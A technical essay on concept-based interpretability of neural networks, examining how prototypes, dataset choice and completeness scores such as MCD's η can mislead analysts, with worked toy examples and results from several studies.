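The top few examples don't show which inputs activate a channel less strongly, for instance at 70% of its maximum. A channel might respond most strongly to police lettering and somewhat less strongly to any dark writing on a white background. If the dataset contains enough police vans, the top examples will all show police lettering. The name "police lettering" would then be too narrow, and an analyst might be puzzled when the channel also contributes to the ambulance logit.

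A simple remedy is to divide the inputs into bands by activation and show a random sample from each. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used a similar method in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of an early Google language model that turns text into lists of numbers. They sorted sentences into fifths by the activation of a neuron (a single unit) and counted how often each word appeared in each fifth. In one collection of questions, the word "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 rose. The top sentences alone could not have revealed this, because a reader is unlikely to notice that a particular word is missing from ten sentences.

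Inputs with the lowest activation are less informative for MCD than in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, because MCD's lowest possible activation is zero. A zero means only that the concept is absent. Inputs that resemble the prototypes but have low activation would be more useful. If the prototypes all show tyres, and a photograph of a round black speaker has almost no activation, the concept is probably not just "round and black". A steering wheel with high activation would be evidence against naming the concept "tyre".

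### The answer depends on the dataset

A concept's apparent meaning can also change greatly from one dataset to another, as neurons in BERT show. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from the website Quora, passages from a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, other Wikipedia text, and novels. In the Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, its top sentences described events and began with a date. In the novels, its top sentences described someone taking an object out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. Each set of examples on its own would have suggested a clear meaning for the neuron.

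To find out how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Two people judged each set, knowing which source the sentences came from but not whether they were top examples or a random selection.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
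| At random | 29 | 14% |

The most worrying result comes from comparing the first two rows. The top sentences for a random direction were as likely to share a pattern as those for a neuron, even though training isn't expected to give a random direction a meaning. A coherent set of prototypes is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned the corresponding concept. Across the four sources, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

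Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. The four sources occupy separate regions of BERT's feature space, so the furthest sentence in a given direction comes from a different region for each source. Similar sentences also lie close together, so a small group at the edge of a region tends to share a topic, whatever the direction. Finally, some people see patterns more readily than others. One of the six annotators reported an average of 1.6 patterns per direction, and another reported 0.56.

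These results come from one language model and a single vector per sentence, so they don't show how often the same thing happens with images. But the first two explanations don't depend on language. Photographs of similar objects also lie close together in the later layers of a classifier, so an analyst who names concepts from prototypes should also look at the top examples for a few random directions or subspaces. If those examples look as coherent as the prototypes, the prototypes don't support the names.

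The other obvious remedy is to search several datasets. In any single source, between 23% and 30% of the neuron–word pairs showed a steady rise or fall in the word's frequency across the five activation bands, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four sources, which is still far more than expected by chance. Some directions in BERT therefore have a stable meaning, but mostly for ordinary words such as "can", "is" and "are". More memorable labels, such as song titles and battle dates, hold for only one source.

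The set of photographs used to study an image network can be too narrow as well as too broad. Achtibat and colleagues point out that if the set consists mostly of birds, the examples will all be birds, so a channel for yellow may look like a channel for yellow feathers. Adding pictures of lemons and taxis would distinguish between the two.

### A few inputs can dominate the examples

Outliers can also distort prototypes, because prototypes depend on so few inputs. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the most unusual 1% of sentences in the Quora questions accounted for 48% of the top-ten places across BERT's 768 neurons. A single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric had 56 of these places. It appears so often more because of its unusual position in feature space than because of what 56 neurons have learned. The changes of meaning between datasets remained after the most unusual sentences were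 removed, so outliers are a separate problem.

Someone could also deliberately change which inputs activate a channel most strongly. Suppose an analyst searches 50,000 photographs and looks at the top eight. Someone who wants to hide what the channel does could retrain the network so that eight harmless photographs activate it most strongly instead. If the network's outputs changed only for those eight, its accuracy on all 50,000 could change by at most 0.016 percentage points, but the explanation would be completely different. Someone who controls the dataset could mislead the analyst without changing the network, by adding a few pictures with extreme activations.

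Relevance Maximization makes such a deception harder if the extra activation doesn't affect the score, because that activation then has no relevance. It offers no protection if the chosen photographs also produce high relevance. An auditor would do better to search photographs that the network's developer has not seen and to sample from the whole activation range, because changing the response to thousands of ordinary photographs without affecting the predictions is much harder than replacing eight examples.

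### Testing a name on new inputs

An analyst who has named a concept can test the name on new inputs. If a channel means "yellow", any yellow input should activate it, including one that looks nothing like the prototypes. Achtibat and colleagues ran such a test on two channels in the first layer of a network trained to recognise birds. The inputs that activated each channel most strongly were green, but the relevance ranking suggested that the network used one of the channels for yellow. The researchers gave both channels small squares of uniform colour and varied the amounts of red and green. Adding red to green, which makes yellow, hardly reduced the first channel's activation but strongly suppressed the second's. The channels' weights explain the difference. Both channels respond to green, but blue suppresses the first and red suppresses the second.

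Few concepts are simple enough to test with coloured squares. The film review experiment by Yeh and colleagues is close to an equivalent for text, but the passages they added to the reviews were among the closest to each concept. The result therefore shows that those passages affect the prediction, but not that the concept's name fits. A stricter test would use new sentences that match the name but avoid the words in the top passages, along with sentences that contain those words but mean something else. For example, "the worst storm of the year" contains a typical word of the most negative concept but does not criticise a film. If it activates the concept as strongly as "a dull and lifeless script", the network has probably learned to react to the word "worst" rather than to criticism.

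## How is completeness measured, and where is the threshold set?

"Completeness" has two meanings in research on concepts. A decomposition satisfies the completeness relation if the contributions of all its concepts and the orthogonal complement add up to the logit, apart from the bias. A completeness score measures how much of the model the listed concepts cover without the complement. MCD's relation holds for any list of concepts, so an analyst needs a score to decide when to stop adding concepts.

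The three-channel network with w = (2, 1, 1) illustrates the difference. For the photograph with φ = (3, 1, 2), concept 1 contributes 4 points, concept 2 contributes 3 and the complement contributes 2. If the analyst deletes concept 2, concept 1 contributes 6 and the complement, which is now larger, contributes 3. If the analyst deletes both concepts, the complement contributes all 9. The contributions sum to 9 in all three cases, but MCD's completeness score drops from 5/6 to 4/6 and then to 0.

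Researchers calculate completeness scores in quite different ways, and a high score by one definition doesn't guarantee a high score by another.

### Recovering the labels from the concepts

Yeh and colleagues measure how accurately one can classify inputs from the concepts alone. They scale the feature vector at each location to length 1 and take its dot product with each concept's direction. Products below a cut-off become zero, because a low value shows only that the patch does not resemble the concept. After another scaling step, a small learned network with 500 hidden units converts the products back into activations. The remaining layers of the original network then classify the input as usual. Training adjusts the small network to get as many labels right as possible, and the score is

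η = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the original network − chance)

A score of 0 means predictions from the concepts are no better than guessing, and 1 means they are as accurate as predictions from the full activations. In their 2022 overview, Yeh and colleagues use a simpler version without the cut-off.

Keeping the original network's later layers, instead of training an entirely new classifier on the concepts, makes the completeness score depend on the model under study and leaves fewer weights to train.

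The four film-review concepts, for example, had a score of 0.97. The network's accuracy was about 90% and chance was 50%, so the concepts alone gave an accuracy of about 50% + 0.97 × 40%, or 88.8%. The same loss of 1.2 percentage points would give a score of about 0.99 in a task with 50 equally common classes, where chance is 2%.

The formula also works for concepts that people supply. *CEBaB* (2022) uses it to evaluate language models on restaurant reviews, with food, service, ambiance and noise as the concepts. All the models scored above 0.9.

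A short list of concepts can still pass on a lot of information, because the small network receives every concept's value at every location. With ten concepts and the 49 locations of VGG-16's last grid, that is 490 numbers per photograph. The score therefore reflects where the concepts occur as well as which ones are present. It also depends on how much the small network can learn, because completeness is defined by the best possible mapping, which training only approximates.

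A more basic problem is that the formula compares predictions with the correct labels rather than with the network's output. Suppose the network classifies 90 of 100 photographs correctly, and predictions made from the concepts are also correct for 90, but the ten errors are on different photographs. The score is 1 even though the two sets of predictions disagree on 20 photographs. The score can exceed 1 if the learned mapping corrects some of the network's mistakes.

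Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, avoid this by using the network's predictions as the labels. They also prove a formula for the simplest case, in which a single concept is either present or absent and the network answers yes (+1) or no (−1). The best achievable accuracy is

½ + ½ [ P(present) · |average answer if present| + P(absent) · |average answer if absent| ]

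For example, suppose half of the inputs contain stripes. The network outputs "zebra" for all of those and for a quarter of the others. The average outputs are 1 and −0.5, so the formula gives ½ + ½ (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.875. This equals the accuracy of guessing "zebra" whenever there are stripes and "not zebra" otherwise, which is right every time for the first half and 75% of the time for the second.

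The formula measures how consistently the network answers when the concept is present, and when it is absent. Feng and colleagues therefore interpret the score as measuring whether the concepts are sufficient for the prediction, not whether they are necessary. To measure necessity, they calculate how often the concept is present when the network answers yes. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) adds that the score can be high even when the prediction bypasses the concepts entirely.

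### When one missing concept reduces the score to zero

Yeh and colleagues illustrate their score with a network that computes XOR. It has m independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Each input counts as one concept.

All m concepts together determine the output, so their score is 1, but the score falls to 0 without the last concept. Suppose there are three concepts and the first two are 1 and 0. The output is 1 if the third is 0, and 0 if the third is 1. Both are equally likely, so knowing the first two concepts doesn't help predict the output.

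An analyst who added these concepts one at a time would see a score of 0 until the last one. If they stopped because the score wasn't improving, they would discard a list that needed only one more concept to be complete. Real networks are unlikely to be this extreme, but the example shows that a flat score doesn't always mean the concepts so far are useless.

### Covering the weight vector

MCD's score, η = 1 − |w^⊥|² / |w|², compares directions instead of predictions. It is the share of w's squared length that the concepts cover, which equals the squared cosine of the angle between w and the concepts' combined span. The example's score of 5/6 corresponds to an angle of about 24 degrees, and a score of 0.5 to 45 degrees.

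Once the concepts are known, this score needs no labels, further photographs or training. However, the model must have a linear head, and each class has its own score. Vielhaben and colleagues believe they were the first to calculate a completeness score directly from a model's parameters.

The sudden jump in the XOR example cannot happen here. If w is at right angles to every concept, it is also at right angles to every combination of them, so a list with a positive score must contain at least one concept with a positive score by itself. The order can still affect how much each concept seems to add. For a class with weight vector (0, 1, 0), concept 1 alone scores 0, concept 2 alone scores 0.5, and the two together score 1.

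The two definitions can give the same concepts different scores. Suppose the third channel of the example network has the value 2 in every photograph. The concepts cover the other two channels, which contain everything that varies, so a learned mapping can fill in the missing 2 and reproduce every prediction. The simpler version of the accuracy-based score is then at least 1, while MCD's score remains 0.83. If the third channel varied greatly and the others hardly at all, MCD's score would still be 0.83, but the concepts would help little in recovering the predictions.

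### Bounds based on reconstruction error

In their framework of September 2026, Kůr and colleagues measure incompleteness as an error in the network's output. They describe a set of concepts as an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns activations into an amount or a vector for each concept, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from these. Running the rest of the network on the rebuilt activations gives a rebuilt output. The framework has four main errors, each a root mean square over a set of inputs:

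- Reconstruction error (RE) is the distance between the original and the rebuilt activations.
- Fidelity error (FE) is the difference between the original and the rebuilt output.
- Model completeness error (MCE) is the difference between the original output and the best estimate that any function could make from the encoded concepts.
- Attribution error (ATE) is the difference between the original output and the sum of the concepts' contributions, plus a baseline.

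The first three form a chain:

MCE ≤ FE ≤ L · RE

The first inequality holds because decoding the concepts and running the rest of the network is one of the functions allowed in MCE, so the best function does at least as well. The second holds because L is the Lipschitz constant of the rest of the network, so the output error for each input is at most L times the activation error. The same bound holds after squaring, averaging and taking the root.

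In the example network, rebuilding the photographs with φ = (3, 1, 2) and φ = (0, 1, 2) without the complement gives (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the reconstruction error is 2. Apart from the bias, the scores change from 9 and 3 to 7 and 1, so the fidelity error is also 2. The model completeness error is 0, because a different function could add the missing 2 points. For a single class with a linear head, L is the length of w, or about 2.45. L times the reconstruction error is therefore about 4.9, and the chain is 0 ≤ 2 ≤ 4.9.

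For MCD, η gives a tighter version of the second inequality. The lost part of φ lies in the complement, so it affects the score only through w^⊥, whose length, √(1 − η) · |w|, can replace L. In the example, the length is 1, so the bound is 2, which equals the fidelity error. At η = 0.5, the bound is still 71% as large as with L.

The chain requires L to be finite, as it is for networks with linear layers and ReLU. Multiplying the constants of several layers gives a valid L, but it may be far too large to be informative. Yeh and colleagues had already warned that a small reconstruction error can lead to a large output error when non-linear layers follow, which the inequality allows when L is large.

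If the reconstruction is perfect, FE and MCE are zero for any value of L. MCD with its complement reconstructs every feature vector perfectly, so Kůr and colleagues can treat MCD's completeness relation as a special case of their results.

For attributions, the bound is

ATE ≤ FE + additivity error

The additivity error is the gap between the sum of the contributions and the rebuilt output. The bound follows from the triangle inequality, because the distance from the original output to the sum is at most the distance from the original output to the rebuilt output plus the additivity error. If the decoder and the head are both linear, apart from constants, the additivity error is zero and ATE equals FE.

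A small gap between the summed contributions and the rebuilt output is therefore no evidence that the concepts account for the original output. In the ResNet-50 experiments, linear decoders had almost no additivity error, but their fidelity error for the predicted class was about 6 logit points.

Kůr and colleagues also compared the bounds with the actual errors. The fidelity error was only 9% to 11% of the bound L · RE at the last grid, and 25% to 27% after pooling. They explain that the reconstruction errors lie mostly in directions to which the head responds weakly, whereas L describes the direction to which it responds most strongly. At the last grid, errors at different locations also partly cancel when pooling averages them.

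The gap between MCE and FE is harder to measure, because nobody can try every possible function. Kůr and colleagues trained replacement functions to estimate it, and these reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9%. This suggests that the decoders were already using most of the information in the concepts, though a better function might exist.

For non-linear decoders or heads, the framework limits the additivity error by

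M · √(average of |C|⁴)

where C is the vector of all the encoded concepts and M limits how quickly the slope of the output changes as C changes. In the tests with a non-linear decoder, the resulting bound on ATE was between about 1,700 and 2,700 logit points, roughly 250 to 700 times the actual error.

This test also does not meet the theorem's assumptions. The decoder contains a ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, so no finite M exists. Kůr and colleagues estimated M from sampled pairs of nearby inputs to the decoder and acknowledge that the true value could be higher.

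MCE resembles the accuracy-based score, but it measures how well the network's actual outputs can be recovered from the concepts, whether or not those outputs are correct. It also allows any function of the concepts, instead of requiring the network's original later layers, which separates the information in the concepts from the quality of a particular decoder. All of these errors depend on the chosen inputs, so a small error on one collection of photographs doesn't guarantee a small error on another. MCD's score, by contrast, depends only on the weights and the concepts.

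### How researchers choose a threshold

A completeness threshold is the score at which an analyst stops adding concepts. *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (2023) plots the accuracy-based score while adding concepts in order of their significance to an interpretable model. A curve like this can show where further concepts make little difference to the score.

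Yeh and colleagues use a threshold differently, to limit how much completeness they give up for clearer concepts. Their training procedure rewards concepts that differ from each other and whose example patches are similar. They recommend making this reward as strong as possible while the completeness score stays high, usually above 0.95. They report that the exact settings matter little. For example, the score for the animal photographs stayed above 0.9 when the strength of the reward varied tenfold.

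In their main experiments, Vielhaben and colleagues choose the number of concepts for each class so that MCD's score reaches 0.5. There is no mathematical reason to prefer this value. At 0.5, the part of w in the complement is as long as the part that the concepts cover. This threshold can't be compared directly with the 0.95 that Yeh and colleagues use, because MCD's score is a share of the squared length of w, while theirs is a share of accuracy above chance.

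Reaching the threshold does not show that the concepts are good, because there are trivial ways to reach it. A single direction along w has an MCD score of 1, but it only repeats the class score. Vielhaben and colleagues point out that one concept with enough dimensions can also cover most of the feature space, so they report the size of the concepts and the angles between them as well.

### Counting concepts and counting dimensions

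Vielhaben and colleagues compared the methods on ten ImageNet classes, using the ResNet50 with updated weights. The table gives the average number of concepts each method needed to reach η = 0.5, and the average size of those concepts. The last two columns are calculated from these averages, so they are approximate.

| Method | Concepts | Dimensions per concept | Total dimensions | Average η of a random subspace of that size |
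|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCD | 4.8 | 44.2 | 212 | 0.10 |
| MCD with orthogonal concepts | 4.8 | 44.2 | 212 | 0.10 |
| MCD with k-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | 202 | 0.10 |
| PCA (labelled "ICE") | 146.7 | 1 | 147 | 0.07 |

To cover the same share of the weight vector, PCA needs about 147 of the feature space's 2,048 dimensions and MCD needs about 212, roughly 45% more. Vielhaben and colleagues emphasise that PCA needs 30 times as many concepts as MCD and conclude that PCA's explanations are not concise, but each PCA concept has only one dimension.

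Which unit is better depends on what a person has to understand. If all 44 dimensions of a concept describe variations of one thing, such as tyres from different angles, then five concepts are much easier to follow than 147. But if the 44 dimensions contain several unrelated patterns, counting them as one concept hides most of what a person has to understand. The completeness score does not show which case applies.

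PCA's count may also be higher than necessary. PCA normally orders its components by how much the activations vary along them, but a high-variance component may have little effect on a particular class. Because the components are orthogonal, each adds a fixed amount to η, so an analyst could reach 0.5 with the fewest components by starting with those that cover most of w.

These scores can be compared with that of a random subspace. On average, d dimensions chosen at random from F cover d/F of the squared length of any vector. For MCD's 212 dimensions, this is 212/2,048, or about 0.10. MCD's score of 0.5 is about five times that, so the discovered subspaces contain a disproportionate share of what the class relies on. A random subspace would need about 1,024 dimensions to reach the same score. PCA scores higher still, at about seven times the random baseline.

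K-means is the best of the four methods if they are judged only by number of concepts. Vielhaben and colleagues still prefer standard MCD because the k-means concepts look very broad and are hard to tell apart. The angles between subspaces support this. The average distance between concepts was 0.83 for k-means and 1.19 for MCD, on a scale from 0 (aligned subspaces) to 1.57 (orthogonal subspaces). The researchers judged how broad the concepts look by inspecting the prototypes for three classes themselves.

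The first two rows of the table have to be identical, because making MCD's subspaces orthogonal doesn't change their combined span, and η depends only on that span.

### Five concepts in three networks

Vielhaben and colleagues also fixed the number of concepts at five and compared the scores of three networks: a ResNet50 with its original weights, a ResNet50 with updated weights, and Swin-T, a vision transformer. Vision transformers divide a photograph into patches and compare the patches with one another. The updated ResNet50 weights came from a different training procedure, which included a loss that allows several labels per photograph.

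| Network | Accuracy on the ten classes | η with five concepts for "beach wagon" |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original weights | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Swin-T | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| ResNet50, updated weights | 0.84 | 0.49 |

The two ResNets also differ beyond the beach wagon class. On average across the ten classes, the retrained network scored lower with 30 concepts than the original did with three, even though the 30 concepts covered a much larger part of the feature space. Vielhaben and colleagues infer that the retrained network's feature space has a richer structure. They find the similarity between the original ResNet50 and Swin-T interesting because the architectures are so different.

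The results are good evidence that training can change how easily a few concepts cover a class, but "richer structure" is only one possible explanation. MCD builds each concept from the directions in which its group of feature vectors varies most. If the new training procedure made the class weights rely more on directions with little variation, η would fall even if the features were no more varied or complex. Comparing how much the activations vary along w in the two networks would help to test this.

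Swin-T is also harder to compare because its feature vectors have 768 dimensions instead of 2,048. A random subspace of 212 dimensions would score about 0.28 on average in Swin-T, almost three times as high as in a ResNet50. The same score is therefore easier to reach by chance in the transformer, and a fair comparison would take the total dimensions of its concepts into account.

It is also unclear how the three networks' concepts differ in breadth. Vielhaben and colleagues interpret the original ResNet50's concepts as car body, windows, roof, wheels and street, and first describe them as narrower than those of the other two networks. In their summary, however, they call the concepts of the original ResNet50 and Swin-T broad and those of the retrained network narrow. The scores can't show which description is right, because η measures how much of w the concepts cover together, not how specific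 each one is.

These results also make it hard to use one threshold for every network. At η = 0.5, the retrained ResNet50 needs about five concepts per class, while the original would probably need three or fewer. A list that short might combine wheels, windows and bodywork into one concept, and the analyst would have to set a higher threshold to see them separately.

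## What can be concluded when the threshold is reached?

If an analyst adds concepts until MCD's completeness score reaches 0.5, as Vielhaben and colleagues do, the analyst can conclude that the space spanned by the concepts covers half of the squared length of one class's weight vector. It does not follow from the score that the concepts are the ones the network uses, or that they explain half of what it does.

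### An exact sum does not validate the concepts

The completeness relation holds for any list of concepts, however poor, so it does not guarantee that MCD's concepts rely on the network's actual reasoning, as Vielhaben and colleagues write that it does. In the three-channel network with w = (2, 1, 1), suppose the only concept is an arbitrarily picked line, the one through (1, 2, 3). For the photograph with φ = (3, 1, 2), this line contributes 5.5 points and its complement 3.5, which add up to the correct 9.

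The arbitrary line even passes the threshold, with η = 0.58. In three dimensions, about three in ten random lines score at least 0.5. Practically none would in the 2,048 dimensions of a ResNet50, so reaching the threshold there is some evidence that the concepts matter to the class, though the exact sum is not evidence of this in either case.

The relation is still useful because it shows how much of the logit comes from the complement rather than the list. It also applies to the original network rather than to a rebuilt prediction, as in ICE.

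### Many lists share one score

MCD's score, η, depends only on the space that the concepts span together. Replacing concept 2 in the three-channel example reversed the class-level ranking but left η at 5/6. Similarly, in a real network, standard MCD and its orthogonal variant always have the same η, but only standard MCD separates the head from the fur in a photograph of a golden retriever. A 200-dimensional space can be divided into five concepts in infinitely many ways, and η cannot help to choose between them.

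Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, ask under what conditions there is only one right answer. They assume that a fixed number of components, such as a bird's wingspan and beak length, generate each image. If z lists the values of these components, the network's feature vector e must be an invertible linear mixture of them, e = Dz. A discovery method returns a matrix M with one concept direction per row. It identifies the components if, for every image,

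Me = PSz

where P may change the order of the components and S their scale. Each concept then measures exactly one component.

In these theorems M is invertible, so its directions span the whole feature space. Every candidate M therefore has an MCD score of 1, whether its directions match the true components or a useless mixture of them. Identifying the right M requires conditions other than completeness, and Leemann and colleagues describe four sets of them. The first two adapt known results for PCA and independent component analysis (ICA), a method for finding statistically independent directions. The other two are for their own methods, disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) and independent mechanism analysis (IMA).

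| Method | Conditions on the components | Condition on the network | What the method looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | Encodes them at right angles | Uncorrelated directions at right angles |
| ICA | Independent, at most one with a Gaussian distribution | Encodes them as any invertible mixture | Independent directions |
| DMA | Each affects different pixels | As for ICA, and ignores all other changes | Directions sensitive to different pixels |
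| IMA | Their effects on the pixels are at right angles, and their relative strengths vary | As for DMA | Directions whose pixel gradients are at right angles |

The last condition for IMA prevents a particular ambiguity. Leemann and colleagues give the example of a sky that one could divide equally well into left and right or into upper and lower. Suppose two components affect two pixels by (1, 0) and (0, 1). These effects are at right angles, but so are the effects of the components' sum and difference, (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the first component has twice the effect in another image, the effects of the sum and difference become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not at right angles. Only the original pair has effects at right angles in both images.

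On simple synthetic pictures of bars, DMA and IMA recovered the components perfectly when their conditions held and failed otherwise. The results were weaker on a trained classifier, which Leemann and colleagues tested using pictures of coloured geometric shapes with six known components. On a score where 1 is perfect recovery, ICA reached 0.65 and DMA 0.37 when the components were independent. When two components were strongly correlated, DMA reached 0.41 and ICA 0.31. Even the better method was far from perfect in each case, and an analyst who doesn't know how the components are related can't tell which method to use. One reason for the low scores may be that only four of the six components determined the class, so training did little to make the network encode the other two cleanly.

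They also applied DMA to a ResNet50 trained on photographs of birds. The first of its 30 concepts ran from white birds to black ones, which is easy to understand. But nobody knows the true components of those photographs, so the researchers could only compare the concepts with human labels. They acknowledge that most practical cases do not strictly meet the assumptions.

Even a perfect identifiability result would concern the components that generated the data, whereas Vielhaben and colleagues use MCD to find the concepts that the network learned. The two need not match. If a network has merged "white bird" and "water" into one pattern, a method that returns them separately describes the photographs correctly but hides the fact that the network merged them.

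The linear head computes w · φ, and this product is the same wherever an analyst places the boundary between two concepts. A theorem about the last layer therefore probably cannot identify which division the network itself uses. Evidence for a particular division would have to come from elsewhere, such as the layers that produce φ.

### Half of the squared weights is not half of the model

The score also doesn't measure how strongly photographs activate the complement. In the three-channel network, the two concepts cover 83% of the squared weights. But for a photograph with φ = (1, 0, 10), they contribute 2 points to the logit and the complement contributes 10, because its activation is large even though its weight is small.

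The score η limits how strongly activation outside the concepts can affect the logit. One unit of activation can change the logit by up to √η · |w| within the concept subspace and by up to √(1 − η) · |w| within its complement, so the maximum effect in the complement is √((1 − η)/η) times the maximum in the concept subspace.

| η | Example | Largest effect per unit in the complement, relative to the concepts |
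|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | Retrained ResNet50, "beach wagon" | 102% |
| 0.84 | Swin-T, "beach wagon" | 44% |
| 0.89 | Original ResNet50, "beach wagon" | 35% |
| 0.95 | | 23% |
| 0.99 | | 10% |

At a score of about 0.5, the complement can affect the logit as strongly as the concepts can. At 0.99, it would need activations ten times as large as the concepts' to have the same effect. Whether such activations occur depends on the photographs, so it cannot be determined from the weights.

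η concerns one class at a time, but a prediction depends on how the logits of several classes compare, so η = 0.5 does not mean that the concepts account for half of the correct predictions. If the three-channel network has a second class with the weight vector (2, 1, −1), the concepts cover 83% of the squared weights for this class too. For φ = (3, 1, 2), the concepts contribute 7 to each class's logit, while the complement adds 2 to the first and subtracts 2 from the second, so the complement alone decides the prediction. An analyst can detect this by calculating η for the difference between the two weight vectors, (0, 0, 2), which gives zero.

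New data raises a similar problem. If the photographs change from daylight to night, η stays the same even though the complement might contribute much more, so a constant score doesn't show that the explanation still fits.

### Recovering the labels is not recovering the model

Accuracy-based scores measure predictions, but those predictions may depend partly on the learned mapping. Suppose a network has a channel that is active exactly when a photograph shows a police van, but the channel's weight is zero for every class, so the network never uses it. A mapping like the one in Yeh and colleagues' method can still use the channel to produce activations that the head classifies as "police van". The channel would then get a high completeness score, although deleting it would not change any logit and its MCD score would be zero.

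Yeh and colleagues note that their formula can also measure how well concepts explain a dataset without any network, if the labels replace the network's output. The score is therefore close to a measure of the data.

The risk is greater if the original network's later layers are not used. In *GCExplainer*, Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) look for concepts in graph neural networks, which classify graphs or their nodes. They group a late layer's activations with k-means, and each node's cluster is its concept. A decision tree then predicts a node's correct class from its concept, and the tree's accuracy on test data is the completeness score.

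One of Magister and colleagues' datasets, BA-Shapes, is a graph of 700 nodes with 80 small "house" structures attached to a base. The network classifies each node as being at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside one. With ten concepts, the completeness score was 0.964 and the network's accuracy was 0.956. Magister and colleagues take a score close to the network's accuracy as a sign that the concepts represent its reasoning well.

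However, we can infer little from the two figures about how often the tree and the network agree. If both figures refer to the same nodes, the tree and the network could disagree on anywhere from 0.8% to 8% of them. On four of the seven datasets, the tree was more accurate than the network it was supposed to explain.

| Dataset | Completeness score | Network's accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
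| REDDIT-BINARY | 0.967 | 0.899 | +0.068 |
| BA-Grid | 1.000 | 0.952 | +0.048 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.964 | 0.956 | +0.008 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.965 | 0.957 | +0.008 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.949 | 0.955 | −0.006 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.713 | 0.869 | −0.156 |
| BA-Community | 0.678 | 0.990 | −0.312 |

The perfect score on BA-Grid is the clearest problem. A tree that classifies every node correctly must differ from the network on every node the network gets wrong, so it cannot explain any of the network's mistakes, which are often what an analyst most wants to understand.

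The score is also easy to overestimate because it does not correct for chance. Magister and colleagues write that the concepts describe 71.3% of Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules in two classes, but always guessing the more common class would be right at least half the time. With chance set at 50%, the formula of Yeh and colleagues gives 0.58.

### A complete list can be unreadable

Neither kind of score requires a concept to make sense to people. If a highly complete list is incoherent, the network may be using concepts that are hard to explain, as Yeh and colleagues suggest, or the list may divide the space badly. For example, replacing "tyre" and "livery" with two blends of both leaves MCD's score unchanged but makes each concept harder to recognise. An analyst should try other divisions of the space before calling the network incomprehensible.

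Yeh and colleagues train their concepts to be coherent as well as complete. Vielhaben and colleagues object that rewarding interpretability in this way can make a network look more interpretable than it is. They accept that their own concepts may confuse non-experts, because networks probably don't rely entirely on features that people would recognise. The objection is reasonable, but leaving out the reward does not ensure that the network itself uses MCD's division into concepts.

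### What the score does support

If η is exactly 1 for a class, its whole weight vector lies in the span of the concepts. The complement then adds nothing to that class's logit for any photograph, including new ones. This conclusion covers only that class and doesn't favour any particular division into concepts. If η is 1 for every class, the concepts determine all the predictions.

A completeness score below 1 can still be used to set a limit on the complement's effect, provided one also knows how strongly a photograph activates the complement. Comparing the score with the random baseline shows whether the list of concepts has captured more than chance would.

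The score matters most for claims that a network does not use some feature. If an auditor lists concepts for "carton" up to η = 0.5 and none of them looks like a watermark, the auditor cannot conclude that the network ignores watermarks. As the table of ratios shows, a direction in the complement could affect the logit as much as any listed concept. The same caution applies to the low score on BA-Community. The network classified 99% of the nodes correctly and the tree only 68%, so the concepts had lost distinctions that the network could make. Magister and colleagues believe that concepts from the base graph had crowded out the others.

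A high score makes such a claim more plausible but doesn't prove it, because the watermark could be part of a large subspace that the auditor has named "cardboard". If the auditor can find a direction u for watermarks, as in TCAV, it is better to check directly whether w · u is close to zero. This test doesn't need a complete list of concepts, but it depends on having the right direction.

### A stricter test: which concepts guarantee a prediction?

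Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, ask which concepts are enough for a particular prediction. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that, when kept, preserves the predicted class whichever other concepts are erased, and no smaller subset of it does the same. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction.

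For example, suppose the three-channel network answers "yes" when w · φ is above 4.5, and erasing a concept means deleting its part of φ. For the photograph with φ = (3, 1, 2), the contributions are 4, 3 and 2. With the complement, concept 1 gives 6 and concept 2 gives 5, so each concept is an abductive explanation on its own. The only contrastive explanation is both concepts together, because the answer changes only if both are erased.

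This test is stricter than a completeness threshold because it concerns the prediction itself and every combination of erased concepts. Canizales and colleagues applied it to three kinds of image classifier, with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. They used CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, to obtain a direction for each concept from its text description. For some satellite images and photographs, one concept was enough, such as "harbour" for a ship.

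But the guarantee depends on the complement too. In the toy example, neither concept would be enough if the complement were missing, since 4 and 3 are both below 4.5. The researchers' own erasure method changes a feature vector z to

r = z − CG⁺(Cᵀz − t)

The columns of C are the concept directions. The list t holds the desired dot product of each direction with the new vector. This is zero for an erased concept and the original value for the others. G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of CᵀC and accounts for overlaps between directions. The formula subtracts only a combination of concept directions, so the part of z at right angles to all of them is unchanged. If that part alone is enough for the prediction, the minimal explanation is the empty set.

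Another erasure method, SpLiCE, rebuilds the feature vector from a small number of concepts and drops the rest. With the VGG19 classifiers, this often changed the prediction before the researchers had erased anything, so they stopped using SpLiCE for those networks. The changed predictions matter for a completeness analysis because they show that the rebuilt vectors lacked something the classifiers needed.

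The guarantee also depends on an assumption, because nobody can test every combination of 300 concepts. Canizales and colleagues assume monotonicity, which means that restoring an erased concept never turns the original prediction into a different one. One test with everything outside the set erased is then enough. A concept with negative relevance can violate monotonicity, because restoring it lowers the logit.

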